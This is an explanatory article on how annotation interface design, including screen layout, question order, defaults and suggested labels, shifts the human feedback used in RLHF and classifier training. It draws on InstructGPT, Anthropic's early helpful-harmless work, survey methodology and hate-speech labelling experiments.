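# How annotation interface design shapes the human feedback used to align AI models

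## How human feedback reaches a model, and what the interface decides

Human feedback is information that people supply, by writing, comparing or checking text, so that an AI model behaves as its developers and users want. Anyone who supplies it is an annotator, whether a contractor on an hourly wage or a chatbot user who picks one of two answers. Annotators give their judgements through an annotation interface, which is the screen and workflow they use, including the layout, question, answer options, suggestions and pace. The design of the interface can change the judgements. This matters for AI alignment, the effort to make models act as people intend, because training software receives only an annotator's click or text, not the thinking behind it.

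The best-known way of using such feedback is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became prominent when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the early recipe into three steps. Developers first teach a model to answer requests. They then train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and finally train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly.

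### Demonstrations, comparisons and verdicts

A demonstration is an example answer, written or edited by a person, that developers train a model to imitate. This training, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), adjusts the model so that each fragment of the demonstration becomes more probable given the text before it. The model is trained to reproduce everything the annotator typed, including its length and format.

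OpenAI's InstructGPT, the model that set the pattern for RLHF, began this way. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, whose demonstrations covered roughly 13,000 training prompts. The interface affected the makeup of that dataset. Early in the project, it asked contractors to write each instruction as a general template with several worked examples, and the researchers built multiple training items from each template. Contractors' prompts therefore outnumber customers' prompts in the training set by 11,295 to 1,430.

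Preference data are records of which of two or more model responses a person judged better. Comparing is easier than writing, so people can often say which of two poems they like without being able to write either. As Lambert points out, the preferred response is only better than the others shown, and all of them may be wrong.

An oversight signal is a person's judgment of whether an AI output or action is correct or acceptable. InstructGPT's contractors gave such judgments when they answered yes-or-no questions about a response, such as whether it gave harmful advice. In mathematics, annotators can mark each step of a model's solution as correct, neutral or incorrect, and developers can train a model to predict those marks.

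### From a click to a trained model

Preference comparisons take the longest route into a model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes this route in the system that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used for its early research. An annotator typed a request, saw two responses, and clicked a button on a graded scale from a strong preference for response A to a strong preference for response B. The researchers kept a preference only if it was stronger than the weakest option on the scale, and they stored it as a binary record of the conversation so far, the chosen response and the rejected one. They made no further use of how strong the preference was.

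Such records train a reward model, a model that scores responses. Developers usually start from a language model that has already been through SFT and replace the part that predicts the next word with a part that outputs a single number. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952, connects these numbers to people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

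Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it.

To fit the reward model, software scores both responses in a record and uses the formula to compute the probability of the annotator's actual choice. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is 0.13 if the chosen response leads by 2 points and 2.13 if it trails by 2. The software then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the loss, raising the score of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and repeats this across the dataset. The lower the probability of the annotator's choice, the more strongly the loss pushes the score difference. The push is about seven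 times as strong when the chosen response trails by 2 points as when it leads by 2.

The formula has no term for the interface, so a considered judgement, a slip of the mouse and a habit of clicking on the left all enter the loss in the same way. If annotators would otherwise split evenly between two responses, and some feature of the interface moves the split to 60–40, the fitted difference in scores goes from 0 to about 0.4. By Bai and colleagues' conversion, that is about 70 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings.

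The harm an interface effect does depends on whether it is tied to a property of the responses. If annotators favour the left-hand response and software assigns sides at random, the habit adds noise, which shrinks the differences between scores without favouring any kind of answer. If a cramped layout makes annotators favour short answers, answers score higher for being short. Hiring more annotators does not average out this systematic error, because it pushes many of them the same way.

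Testing the reward model on more clicks from the same interface would not reveal the problem. Bai and colleagues tested whether their reward models' probabilities matched annotators' choices on data held back from training. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons matched very well, and those trained on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident. But the test measures how well a model predicts clicks, and the same annotators often preferred responses with broken web links. The detailed instructions asked annotators to check facts, though the researchers did not expect them to do much fact-checking.

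In the last stage, the language model answers a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels at this stage, so the annotators' clicks influenced answers that no annotator had judged. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point, because reward models can become unreliable. Bai and colleagues found that this happened when training pushed scores far above the range they had tested. Developers can also skip the separate reward model by using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs themselves but still depends on the same clicks.

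### What the designer of an interface chooses

Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 141 papers and proposed treating feedback as a measurement. What the measurement contains depends on the design of the interface. It also depends on the state of the annotator, who may be tired or lack knowledge, and on the state of the model. This is a classification and gives no sizes for any effect, but it is a useful corrective to the idea that a preference sits in someone's head waiting for a button. For text annotation, the main choices are these:

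- Arrangement on the screen: which response comes first or stands on the left, and how much of the conversation stays in view.
- Wording of the question: "more helpful" and "more honest" can pick out different responses.
- Answer format: two buttons, a graded scale, a full ranking or a text box, with or without a way to declare a tie.
- Defaults: whether an answer is already selected or highlighted, and stands unless the annotator changes it.
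- Suggestions: whether a label or draft from a model appears before or during the judgement.
- Order of tasks: which items come first, and whether annotators rate each response alone before comparing them.
- Time allowed: deadlines and visible timers, but also pay. Bai and colleagues note that payment per task encouraged quicker conversations.

### Screens that developers have used

Anthropic's 2022 screen had no tie button. Lambert describes its scale as having eight points, an even number, which forces annotators to lean one way. But the instructions told annotators to click one of the small buttons near the middle when two responses were equally good or bad. Since the researchers discarded the weakest preferences, those buttons worked much like a tie button, and an annotator's slight but real preference could be discarded too.

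The interface also shaped the conversation, because the response an annotator chose became the next turn. Annotators picked the more helpful response when the aim was to collect helpful behaviour, and the more harmful one when the aim was red-teaming, which means deliberately provoking bad behaviour. Bai and colleagues came to believe that this had made it difficult to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and advised others to have annotators steer mostly towards the better response. They did not test this explanation by comparing the two approaches side by side. Later they let some annotators edit responses, and recorded each edited version as better than the original without asking anyone to compare them.

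OpenAI's screen for InstructGPT required more work from each annotator. The contractor first rated the quality of every response from 1 to 7 and answered the yes-or-no questions, then ranked all the responses from best to worst. The page displayed a running total of the time spent. Each ranking covered four to nine responses, which yielded 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. This saved labour, but when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together for training, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, picking up quirks of the training data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. The screen encouraged ties between responses of similar quality, and the researchers dropped these ties from training.

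ChatGPT users have seen a much simpler version, in which two answers to their question appear side by side and they pick one. Lambert reproduces an example in which two test versions of ChatGPT gave answers so similar in content that the choice between them provided little information. These annotators are unpaid and are asked to choose while they are doing something else. Depending on the product, a company may train on their choices or only use them to compare models. Arena, a public website where visitors compare responses from anonymous models, does include a tie button.

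Comparing the published figures for these systems does not reveal the effect of the interface. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, while Anthropic's researchers agreed with their annotators about 63% of the time. But the two projects differed in their tasks, in how they selected annotators and in whose judgements they compared, as well as in their interfaces. Isolating the interface's effect requires an experiment that changes only the interface.

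Such experiments are scarce within RLHF. Lambert calls the interface "more of an art than a science" and says that the effect of subtle changes on how people interact with a model is not well studied. For example, users may judge a reasoning model less intelligent if it replies too quickly. In *Lecture 8* of a course based on the book, Lambert goes further and says that "every interface shapes the preference it captures". This general claim is plausible, but it leaves open whether a given change matters enough to worry about. Secrecy makes that hard to find out. As of 2026, according to Lambert, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them.

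### Where people still come in

Human feedback makes up a smaller share of the feedback used to train models in 2026 than it did in 2022. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program rather than an annotator checks whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests. For tasks without a checkable answer, developers can have another AI model compare responses or grade them against a written list of criteria. Price is a large part of the appeal. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while an AI label costs less than a cent.

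AI has replaced human feedback unevenly. Model-written answers have largely displaced human demonstrations, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. It is less clear how far AI has replaced people in labelling preference data. Academic studies find that AI labels perform about as well as human ones, but leading developers still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage, and the mix of human and AI labels behind the latest models is not public. Evaluation still depends on people to write benchmarks and establish the right answers, even where AI models do the scoring. Businesses also buy human comparisons. Lambert reports that Arena reached an annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within roughly eight months of starting to sell such tests to businesses.

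Lambert's rule of thumb for choosing between the two sources is that human data have high noise and low bias, while AI data have the reverse. The agreement figures above make the high noise in human data plausible, but the claim of low bias assumes that annotators' mistakes mostly go in different directions. That assumption is less safe when all the annotators use the same interface.

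## Survey research and psychology on why an interface changes answers

Pollsters faced this problem long before AI developers did, because a questionnaire is also an interface. Survey researchers have spent decades changing one feature at a time and comparing the answers. Krosnick and Presser (2009), in *Question and Questionnaire Design*, divide careful answering into four steps. The respondent works out what the question means, searches memory for relevant information, combines it into a judgement and picks the option that fits best. An annotator comparing two chatbot responses does much the same, though more of the relevant information is on the screen. People can make mistakes at any step, and the remedy depends on where the mistake occurs.

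### Answers without an opinion

Some people have no judgement to report and answer anyway. In 1947 the market researcher Sam Gill asked Americans about a law that did not exist, and 70% claimed to have an opinion on it. Converse found something similar for real policies in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*. Researchers asked the same American voters the same questions about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 took the same side both times, compared with the 10 expected if they had answered by flipping a coin.

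Suppose that each respondent either holds a fixed view or flips a coin. If a share s holds a view, the share answering consistently is s + (1 − s)/2, and setting that to 0.65 gives s = 0.3. On this crude model, which counts real changes of mind as coin flips, 70% of respondents had no opinion. Converse estimated from voting records that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would have stayed on the same side, compared with 13 in 20 respondents.

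If the interface favours neither side, answers from people without an opinion split about evenly. But these people are probably also the easiest to influence. If they make up 70% of respondents and a layout moves their answers from 50–50 to 60–40, the overall result moves by 7 percentage points, even though nobody with an opinion has changed their answer.

The 70% figure should not be applied to annotation. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this research to RLHF in *Position*. They accept that comparing two concrete responses can be easier than answering an abstract policy question, and that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They expect more trouble with judgements about harm, political neutrality or emotional support. They also audited two datasets and found inconsistency that leaned in particular directions.

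They also describe a failure at the first step. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can answer consistently, so repeating the question would not reveal that they interpret it differently.

### Settling for a good-enough answer

Other respondents could form a judgement but don't make the effort. Krosnick calls this satisficing, a term borrowed from the economist Herbert Simon. In its weak form, people go through all four steps carelessly and take the first answer that seems acceptable. In its strong form, they skip the memory search and the judgement, and look for a cue in the question that suggests an answer they could defend. Satisficing should become more common as the task gets harder and as the respondent's ability or motivation falls.

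The theory predicts that people reading a list will favour the early options, because they start at the top, find reasons in favour of the first few and then tire. When an interviewer reads the list aloud, it predicts that people will favour the last options, which are freshest in memory. The experiments that Krosnick and Presser review mostly fit this pattern, and several found stronger effects among people with weaker cognitive skills. For annotation on a screen, the theory suggests an advantage for whichever response people read first. This prediction is less certain, because two long responses are harder to hold in memory than a list of short options.

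Saying yes is the easiest way to answer a yes-or-no question. Averaged over 10 studies, 52% of people agreed with a statement, while 42% disagreed with its opposite. In 7 other studies, 22% agreed with both a statement and its opposite, and 10% disagreed with both. Krosnick and Presser estimate the average effect of this tendency to agree at about 10%. People are also much more likely to answer a factual yes-or-no question correctly when the correct answer is yes.

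This tendency to say yes is a risk on any screen that shows a suggested label and asks whether it is correct, because annotators who want to save effort and annotators who agree with the label click the same button. Krosnick and Presser recommend dropping such questions and asking people to choose between competing answers. They doubt that researchers can solve the problem by identifying habitual yes-sayers and adjusting their answers, because the tendency depends on circumstances such as fatigue and the difficulty of the question, as well as on the person.

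Some design faults make ratings noisier without biasing them in one direction. In one set of experiments, researchers removed the middle option from rating scales, and respondents chose at random between the moderate points on either side of the gap. The ratings became less reliable, but random choices favour neither end of the scale. Satisficing doesn't explain every response pattern either. It predicts that people with less education will choose middle options more often, but four studies found no such link.

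### Preferences made on the spot

Even a conscientious annotator's answers can depend on the interface. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes evidence that people often have no ready-made ranking and build one when asked. Theories of rational choice assume procedure invariance, which means that two equivalent ways of asking should put the options in the same order. Preference reversals violate this assumption. In the standard demonstration, people choose a bet with a good chance of a modest prize over a bet with a small chance of a large one, then put a higher price on the bet they turned down. A common explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the prize money. Lichtenstein and Slovic's edited book, *The Construction of Preference*, describes such differences between choosing and pricing as systematic.

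The equivalent in annotation would be a person who rates response A above response B when scoring each alone but prefers B when comparing them side by side. More pay or time might reduce satisficing, but it is less clear that either would make the two procedures produce the same ranking.

Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist if different procedures reorder them. Ghafouri and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is that an annotator who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak but real preference, and training on it can be defensible. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 75% rate corresponds to a score difference of about 1.1. But the argument requires a range of contexts, and a project that uses one screen throughout samples only one context. The argument also fails if the choice depends on something the model should not learn, such as which response came first.

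Earlier questions can also affect answers, and the effect can vary with age. *Measurement*, a work on ageing and survey answers, discusses two questions about abortion, one about a woman who wants no more children and the other about a birth defect. The order of the questions made a difference of 19.5 percentage points among younger respondents and none among those aged 65 and over. Support for abortion fell with age when the "no more children" question came first, but did not differ by age when it came second. Laboratory experiments trace the pattern to the decline of working memory with age, which weakens the influence of the earlier question. Anyone who saw only one version could have drawn the wrong conclusion about how the generations differ, and developers who compare groups of annotators could make the same mistake.

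### Anchors, defaults and checking someone else's work

Seeing a number or an answer before making a judgment is enough to pull the judgment toward it, an effect called anchoring. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1974 example, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. A plausible suggestion from an AI model might influence people more than an irrelevant number does.

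A default can determine an answer without the person making any judgement, and some people may keep it because they take it for a recommendation. In a dataset, anchoring should shift even the answers that people type themselves towards the value they saw, whereas a default should leave many answers at the preset value.

Asking people to review a model's labels has a close precedent in survey research. Survey organisations have one person code written answers, which means sorting them into categories, and a second person check the result. In dependent verification, the checker sees the first coder's answer. Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012) report in *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* that checkers in their experiments missed at least half of the errors. In a similar task, people who reviewed a list of housing units added only 81% of those missing from it.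 Independent verification hides the first answer from the checker. This avoids the under-detection, but it costs more, is harder to organise and has errors of its own.

Lyberg and colleagues explain the missed errors with four principles, which Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, translate to AI suggestions:

- People save mental effort. They may accept a suggestion without examining it, especially if rejecting it means extra work, such as typing a correction.
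- People rely on rules of thumb. If the first few suggestions are right, an annotator may trust the rest.
- Liking and trust can override reasoning, so someone who thinks well of AI may accept more of its suggestions.
- People expect logic from a system rather than randomness, and may assume that there is a reason behind a suggestion that is simply wrong.

Beck and colleagues tested the first three in an experiment, with mixed results. They derived no hypothesis from the expectation of logic, because accepting a wrong suggestion does not show why the annotator accepted it.

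### Random and systematic error in numbers

Suppose that five annotators vote on whether a response is harmful. It isn't, but each of them independently labels it harmful with probability 0.4. The probability that at least three do so is:

10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.32

The majority of five annotators is wrong 32% of the time, compared with 40% for one person working alone. If the screen suggests the label "harmful" and this raises each annotator's chance of error from 40% to 70%, the majority is wrong 84% of the time. Hiring 25 annotators instead of five would cut the majority's error rate to 15% without the suggestion but raise it to 98% with it.

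Agreement between annotators would hide the problem. Any two annotators give the same label 52% of the time without the suggestion and 58% with it, so the labels look more reliable even though they are worse. Beck and colleagues raise this objection to studies that use agreement as evidence that suggested labels are of high quality. They also cite a 2010 study which found that annotators' errors are more systematic when they start from suggestions than when they work unaided.

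A preference for whichever response comes first needs one extra term, b, in the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(first response preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂ + b)))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores that the two responses deserve. Setting b to 0.4 reproduces the earlier 60–40 split between two equally good responses. If a developer compares models A and B and always shows A's response first, a reward model fitted without b inflates A's reward by 0.4.

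Randomising the order keeps position from favouring either response on average, but it slightly shrinks the measured gap between their scores. For example, the better of two responses with a true gap of 1 might win 80% of the time when it comes first and 65% when it comes second. Its average win rate is then 72.4%, compared with 73.1% if annotators had no position habit. Converting 72.4% back into scores gives a gap of about 0.96. A stronger habit shrinks the gap more, to about 0.45 when b = 2.

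Random ordering counters position bias because software can show any response in any position. It would not correct a bias towards short answers, because a response keeps its length wherever it appears. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that stressful or distressing working conditions can also affect preference labels in a structured way. If stress made annotators favour blander answers, for example, random ordering would not correct that either.

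### When a shift counts as a bias

The voting example assumed that the response was harmless without specifying by whose standard. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers rarely say what role their annotators play, and distinguishes three possible roles: extension, evidence and authority. Coyne applies these mainly to how developers choose, instruct and check annotators, but they also help decide which interface effects are faults.

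Under extension, annotators judge cases on behalf of the designers, who lack the time to judge them all. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. On this view, an annotator is wrong whenever the designers would have answered differently. A suggested label that moves annotators towards the designers' view is therefore an improvement, and an answer key written by the designers is the right test.

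When annotation is treated as evidence, designers use annotators' answers to learn something, which may be a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or a community's opinion. On factual questions, a suggestion can make individual labels more accurate, but it also makes annotators' errors less independent, and the case for trusting a majority depends largely on that independence. On questions of opinion, the aim is to measure how views are distributed. If 40% of people find a joke offensive, then 40% is the right answer, and a suggestion that raises the figure to 70% makes it wrong, no matter how well the annotators agree. Coyne recommends keeping the percentage in such cases because a majority vote discards it.

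If annotators have authority, their decisions count because of who they are. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature", chosen at random or to be representative of the public, whose decisions the company has agreed to respect. A label suggested by the company would then be an intrusion even if it led to wiser decisions. One objection is that annotators who answer to a company cannot have authority over it. Coyne replies that governments set up independent agencies, and that designers can avoid interfering once the process is running. This reply is less convincing for the interface, because the wording and defaults the company chose at the start still affect every decision.

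Habitually picking the first response is a fault in all three roles. Whether most other effects are faults depends on the annotator's role, which real projects tend to leave unclear. InstructGPT's instructions asked for helpful, truthful and harmless outputs without saying whose standard applied, and Coyne suspects that such vagueness partly explains low agreement between annotators. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers let annotators interpret helpfulness and harmlessness for themselves, which Coyne reads as the evidence role. But the researchers also discussed hard cases with the annotators on Slack, which mixed the researchers' own views into the feedback.

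The wording of the question on the screen can make the annotator's role clearer. "Which best fits company policy?" is about the designers' view, while "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" is about the community's. Coyne would go further and collect feedback on different qualities separately, with designers setting a chatbot's tone and a representative group deciding how it handles political controversies. That would cost more, and someone would still have to decide how much each quality counts.

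Some researchers shift answers on purpose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short stretches of play in a driving game, where each move lost 1 point, a coin earned 1 and reaching the goal earned 50. A person could reasonably prefer the stretch that collected more points or the one that showed better decisions. The researchers used training, extra information and reworded questions to steer people towards whichever standard the learning algorithm assumed. They describe this as changing how people express their preferences without changing what they want. That distinction is clear in a game with fixed points, but it is much harder to draw for chatbot responses if, as Slovic argues, people partly work out what they want while answering.

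## Experiments on screen layout and question order

A group of survey researchers in Germany and the United States has tested whether effects known from questionnaires also appear when people label text to train AI models. Their annotators read tweets and judged whether each contained hate speech or offensive language. People disagree about both, so the design of the screen could easily influence their answers.

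### A first experiment with 20 tweets

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights*, changed the structure of this task and compared the resulting labels. Slides by Eckman, Beck and colleagues (2022), *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, describe the experiment. The researchers recruited 1,007 annotators through Prolific, a platform for paid study participants, and had them label 20 tweets. Some annotators chose between hate speech, offensive language and neither on a single screen. Others answered two yes-or-no questions, with either hate speech or offensive language first. Each version came with and without a "don't know" option.

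*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) reports that annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first, 39.3% when it came second, and 41.3% when both questions appeared on a single screen.

The two versions also differed in which answers led to a second question, so the 7-point difference may not be due to question order alone. When the hate speech question came first, annotators saw the question about offensive language only if they answered no. When the offensive language question came first, they saw the question about hate speech only if they answered yes. An annotator in a hurry could therefore finish a tweet in one click by calling it hate speech in the first version, or by calling it inoffensive in the second.

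The totals are consistent with annotators taking these shortcuts. They labeled 82.0% of tweets as hate speech or offensive language when the hate speech question came first, but only 73.1% when the offensive language question did. Survey researchers call giving false answers to shorten a task "motivated misreporting", and *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), a dissertation that includes this experiment, warns that annotators may do it too. The question order could also have changed how annotators actually judged the tweets, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

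The order of the tweets seems to have mattered more. Annotators labelled a middle group of tweets as hate speech 51% of the time after seeing less hateful tweets, but 33% of the time after seeing more hateful ones. Psychologists call this a contrast effect, in which people judge an item as more different from the items around it than they otherwise would. The researchers grouped the tweets by severity, so the 18-point gap is a poor guide to the size of the effect in a shuffled list. All of these figures also depend heavily on which tweets the researchers picked, because there were only 20.

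### Five designs for the same 3,000 tweets

Kern and colleagues ran a larger experiment without the shortcut, so every annotator judged both qualities regardless of earlier answers. They coined the term *annotation sensitivity* for the effect of data collection methods on labels and on the models trained with them.

The researchers took 3,000 tweets from an existing collection of 25,000, choosing many on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Only 36% of the sample had received three identical labels before. They recruited 917 annotators in the United States in late 2022 and randomly assigned each to one of five designs. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, which stayed available throughout, and labelled up to 50 tweets. Each design produced three labels for each tweet, or about 9,000 judgements on each quality.

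| Design | What the annotator did | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single screen | Ticked hate speech, offensive language or both, or chose neither | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Tweet by tweet, hate speech first | Judged hate speech, then saw the same tweet again and judged offensive language | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Tweet by tweet, offensive language first | Judged offensive language, then saw the same tweet again and judged hate speech | 58.5% | 28.2% |
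| Two passes, hate speech first | Judged every tweet for hate speech, then went through them all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Two passes, offensive language first | Judged every tweet for offensive language, then went through them all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suggest that annotators may have ticked one box and moved on, a form of the satisficing described earlier, or that seeing the two categories side by side may have led them to dwell on the difference between them. The researchers also suspect that the single screen is the most common design in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks.

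A third possibility is that annotators tend to answer yes to questions, since in the other four designs they answered a separate question about each quality. Anyone could check the box-ticking explanation using the labels the researchers have released. If annotators merely stopped after one tick, the share of tweets with at least one label should be about the same on the single screen as in the other designs.

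Question order made much less difference than in the 2022 experiment. In the tweet-by-tweet designs, annotators found hate speech in 29.6% of tweets when they judged it first and 28.2% when they judged it second. The gap was 1.4 points, compared with 7.3 in 2022, which suggests that the shortcut caused much of the earlier gap. But the two experiments also used different tweets, so the comparison is not conclusive.

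Even the 1.4-point gap may be due to chance. Kern and colleagues report a t-statistic of 5.93 for it, meaning the gap is about six times its standard error. Researchers usually treat anything above two as statistically significant. The published percentages do not seem to support such a high figure, because the gap would be only about twice its standard error if all the labels were independent. Labels from the same annotator are not independent, and allowing for that would normally reduce the figure further. Comparing the same tweets across designs makes the test more sensitive, but hardly by enough to explain the difference.

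The evidence for an effect of the single screen is much stronger. Offensive-language labels were 7.2 percentage points less common with it than with the tweet-by-tweet design that asked about hate speech first. If differences between annotators explained 3% of the variation in labels, as they did in the 2022 experiment, this gap is about six times its standard error.

In the two-pass designs, annotators applied each label less often when it came second. Offensive-language labels fell from 59.0% to 54.4%, and hate speech labels from 33.5% to 31.8%. Kern and colleagues suggest fatigue as a possible cause, but the annotators were also seeing the tweets for the second time.

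### Which tweets the annotators flagged

Annotators can flag the same percentage of tweets under two designs but choose different tweets. To check for this, the researchers took the majority label for each tweet under each design and measured agreement between designs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language but only 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech.

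The screens did not cause all of this disagreement. Majority votes from two separate groups of three people would often differ even if both groups used identical screens. The researchers did not collect a second batch of labels under any one design, so they could not measure how often this happens.

The differences between the agreement figures are more useful than their absolute level. For offensive language, agreement between the single screen and the other four designs was 0.63 to 0.66, compared with 0.70 to 0.74 among those four. The single screen therefore seems to have changed which tweets annotators flagged, beyond any disagreement that comes from using small groups. For hate speech, the two-pass design that began with offensive language had the lowest agreement with the others.

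### What happened to the models

Kern and colleagues then trained separate classifiers on the labels from each design. They used BERT, an early language model that is small by current standards, with about 110 million parameters. They trained each classifier on 2,250 tweets, with three labels per tweet, and tested it on the other 750. They repeated the training 10 times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

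They scored the classifiers by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of flagged tweets and the share of unflagged tweets that a classifier labels as the annotators did. Guessing gives 0.5. On test labels pooled from all five designs, classifiers trained on single-screen labels scored lowest for offensive language, at 0.772, and those trained on labels from the tweet-by-tweet design with offensive language first scored highest, at 0.802. For hate speech, classifiers trained on labels from that same tweet-by-tweet design scored lowest, at 0.681, and the highest score was 0.704.

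Screen design changed the scores by two or three points, and no design scored best on both tasks. As with Anthropic's test of its reward models, the scores measure only how well a classifier predicts annotators' clicks. In their May 2026 course slides, *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter call the single screen "not ideal". That is a reasonable reading of the offensive-language results, but it is less clear for hate speech, where the classifiers trained on single-screen labels ranked fourth of five, though only 0.014 behind the best.

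The researchers also tested every set of classifiers on the labels from each design separately. Classifiers did no better on test labels from the design they were trained on than on labels from the other designs. They should have done best on labels from their own design if they had learned a different version of hate speech from each one.

The source of the test labels affected scores more than the source of the training labels. Classifiers for offensive language scored below average on labels from the single screen, whichever design had produced their training labels, while classifiers for hate speech scored highest on labels from the single screen. A developer who switched screens between two rounds of testing could mistake the resulting change in scores for an improvement in the model.

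Training seems to have removed some of the disagreement in the labels. Classifiers trained on different designs agreed with one another about hate speech at an alpha of 0.75 to 0.84, compared with 0.48 to 0.60 for the labels themselves. This makes sense if much of the disagreement was random error, which averages out over thousands of labels. But the single screen still stood out for offensive language. Its classifiers agreed with the rest at 0.68 to 0.75, while the others agreed among themselves at 0.86 to 0.90. This gap is consistent with systematic error in the single-screen labels.

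The researchers also tracked how accuracy grew as they added training data. For offensive language, the five curves were close together. For hate speech, classifiers needed more data to reach acceptable accuracy when the labels came from the two-pass design that began with offensive language. This evidence is weaker than the main results because the researchers trained only one model at each data size, so some bumps in the curves are probably due to chance.

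Kern and colleagues note that these differences in labels are noise if each tweet has a right answer. But if the labels from each design are equally valid, the researcher's choice of screen changes the concept that the model learns, which is easy to miss.

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) propose a statistical model that could help resolve this. The basic version treats a label as the true value plus error from three sources: the difficulty of the item, the annotator's habits, and passing circumstances such as tiredness. A second version allows the true value to differ between annotators. But if all the labels were collected with the same screen layout, no statistical model can separate a constant shift caused by that layout from the true value.

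### The order of the items

A follow-up experiment, *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (2024), tested whether people label differently as a task goes on. Beck, its lead author, reports in the dissertation that annotators became less likely to call a tweet hateful or offensive the more tweets they had already labelled. The effect was statistically significant but small, and either fatigue or learning could explain it.

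Unlike the contrast effect, which depends on what the previous items contained, this drift depends only on how many there were. Beck recommends a random order for each annotator because it stops either effect from consistently favouring particular items. Random order does not bring the overall rate back up, because every annotator still gets tired or learns.

Some projects cannot easily shuffle the items they show annotators. In active learning, a model picks the items whose labels would improve it most, and it may pick many similar ones in a row. Beck advises developers to weigh the reduction in labels needed against the bias this order could add.

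Evidence for contrast effects is weaker outside hate speech. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports one annotator's remark that, after several highly subjective texts in a row, they became more sensitive to objectivity and gave the next texts lower subjectivity scores. This is only one person's impression, but it is consistent with a contrast effect.

### Attempts to repeat the results

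No one appears to have replicated the five-design experiment with new annotators. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the original labels as a baseline for a study of language models doing the same task. They calculated that accounting for the choice of design makes the variance of the estimated share of flagged tweets 13 to 15 times what the sample of tweets alone would suggest, which would make the margin of error nearly four times as wide as the usual one. Part of this increase must come from differences between the groups of people who used each design, and the estimate is based on only five designs.

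*Activating the Annotator* (2026) compared an ordinary labelling task with one that drew on annotators' lived experience. The 60 people in the lived-experience group gave an average harm rating of 3.12, against 2.78 among the 44 people in the control group. Their labels for a given item were also more spread out. This supports the general claim that how people reach a judgement can change it, though harm is again a contested concept. The experiment changed the workflow and did not test screen layout or question order.

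### What carries over to preference data

These results apply most directly to yes-or-no safety judgements, such as the questions about harmful advice that InstructGPT's contractors answered. If a developer trains a filter on such labels, a shift of several points changes what the filter blocks. Kern and colleagues chose many divisive tweets, so the shift would probably be smaller on clear-cut cases. Survey research suggests that questions of fact are less sensitive to wording than questions of opinion, so judgements about whether a date is right should be less affected than judgements about whether something is offensive.

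Preference comparisons are different because annotators don't have to decide whether a response is bad enough to count as offensive. If a screen makes them more tolerant of offensive language, they become more tolerant of both responses, so the difference between the two scores should barely change.

For either label, the rise from the lowest rate in the table to the highest is a shift of about 0.3 in log-odds, the unit of score differences in the Bradley-Terry model. If that shift applied to only one of two equally good responses, annotators would split 57–43 instead of evenly, but if it applied equally to both, it would cancel out. The main effect in this experiment was a general change in how readily people flagged tweets, and most of that should disappear in a comparison.

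An interface effect still affects comparisons between responses if it changes how much weight annotators give to one quality over another. For example, InstructGPT's contractors ranked responses just after answering questions about harm, so they may have given harm more weight than they otherwise would have. The small effect of question order in the tweet-by-tweet designs is mildly reassuring, but those annotators judged each quality separately, without having to trade one off against the other.

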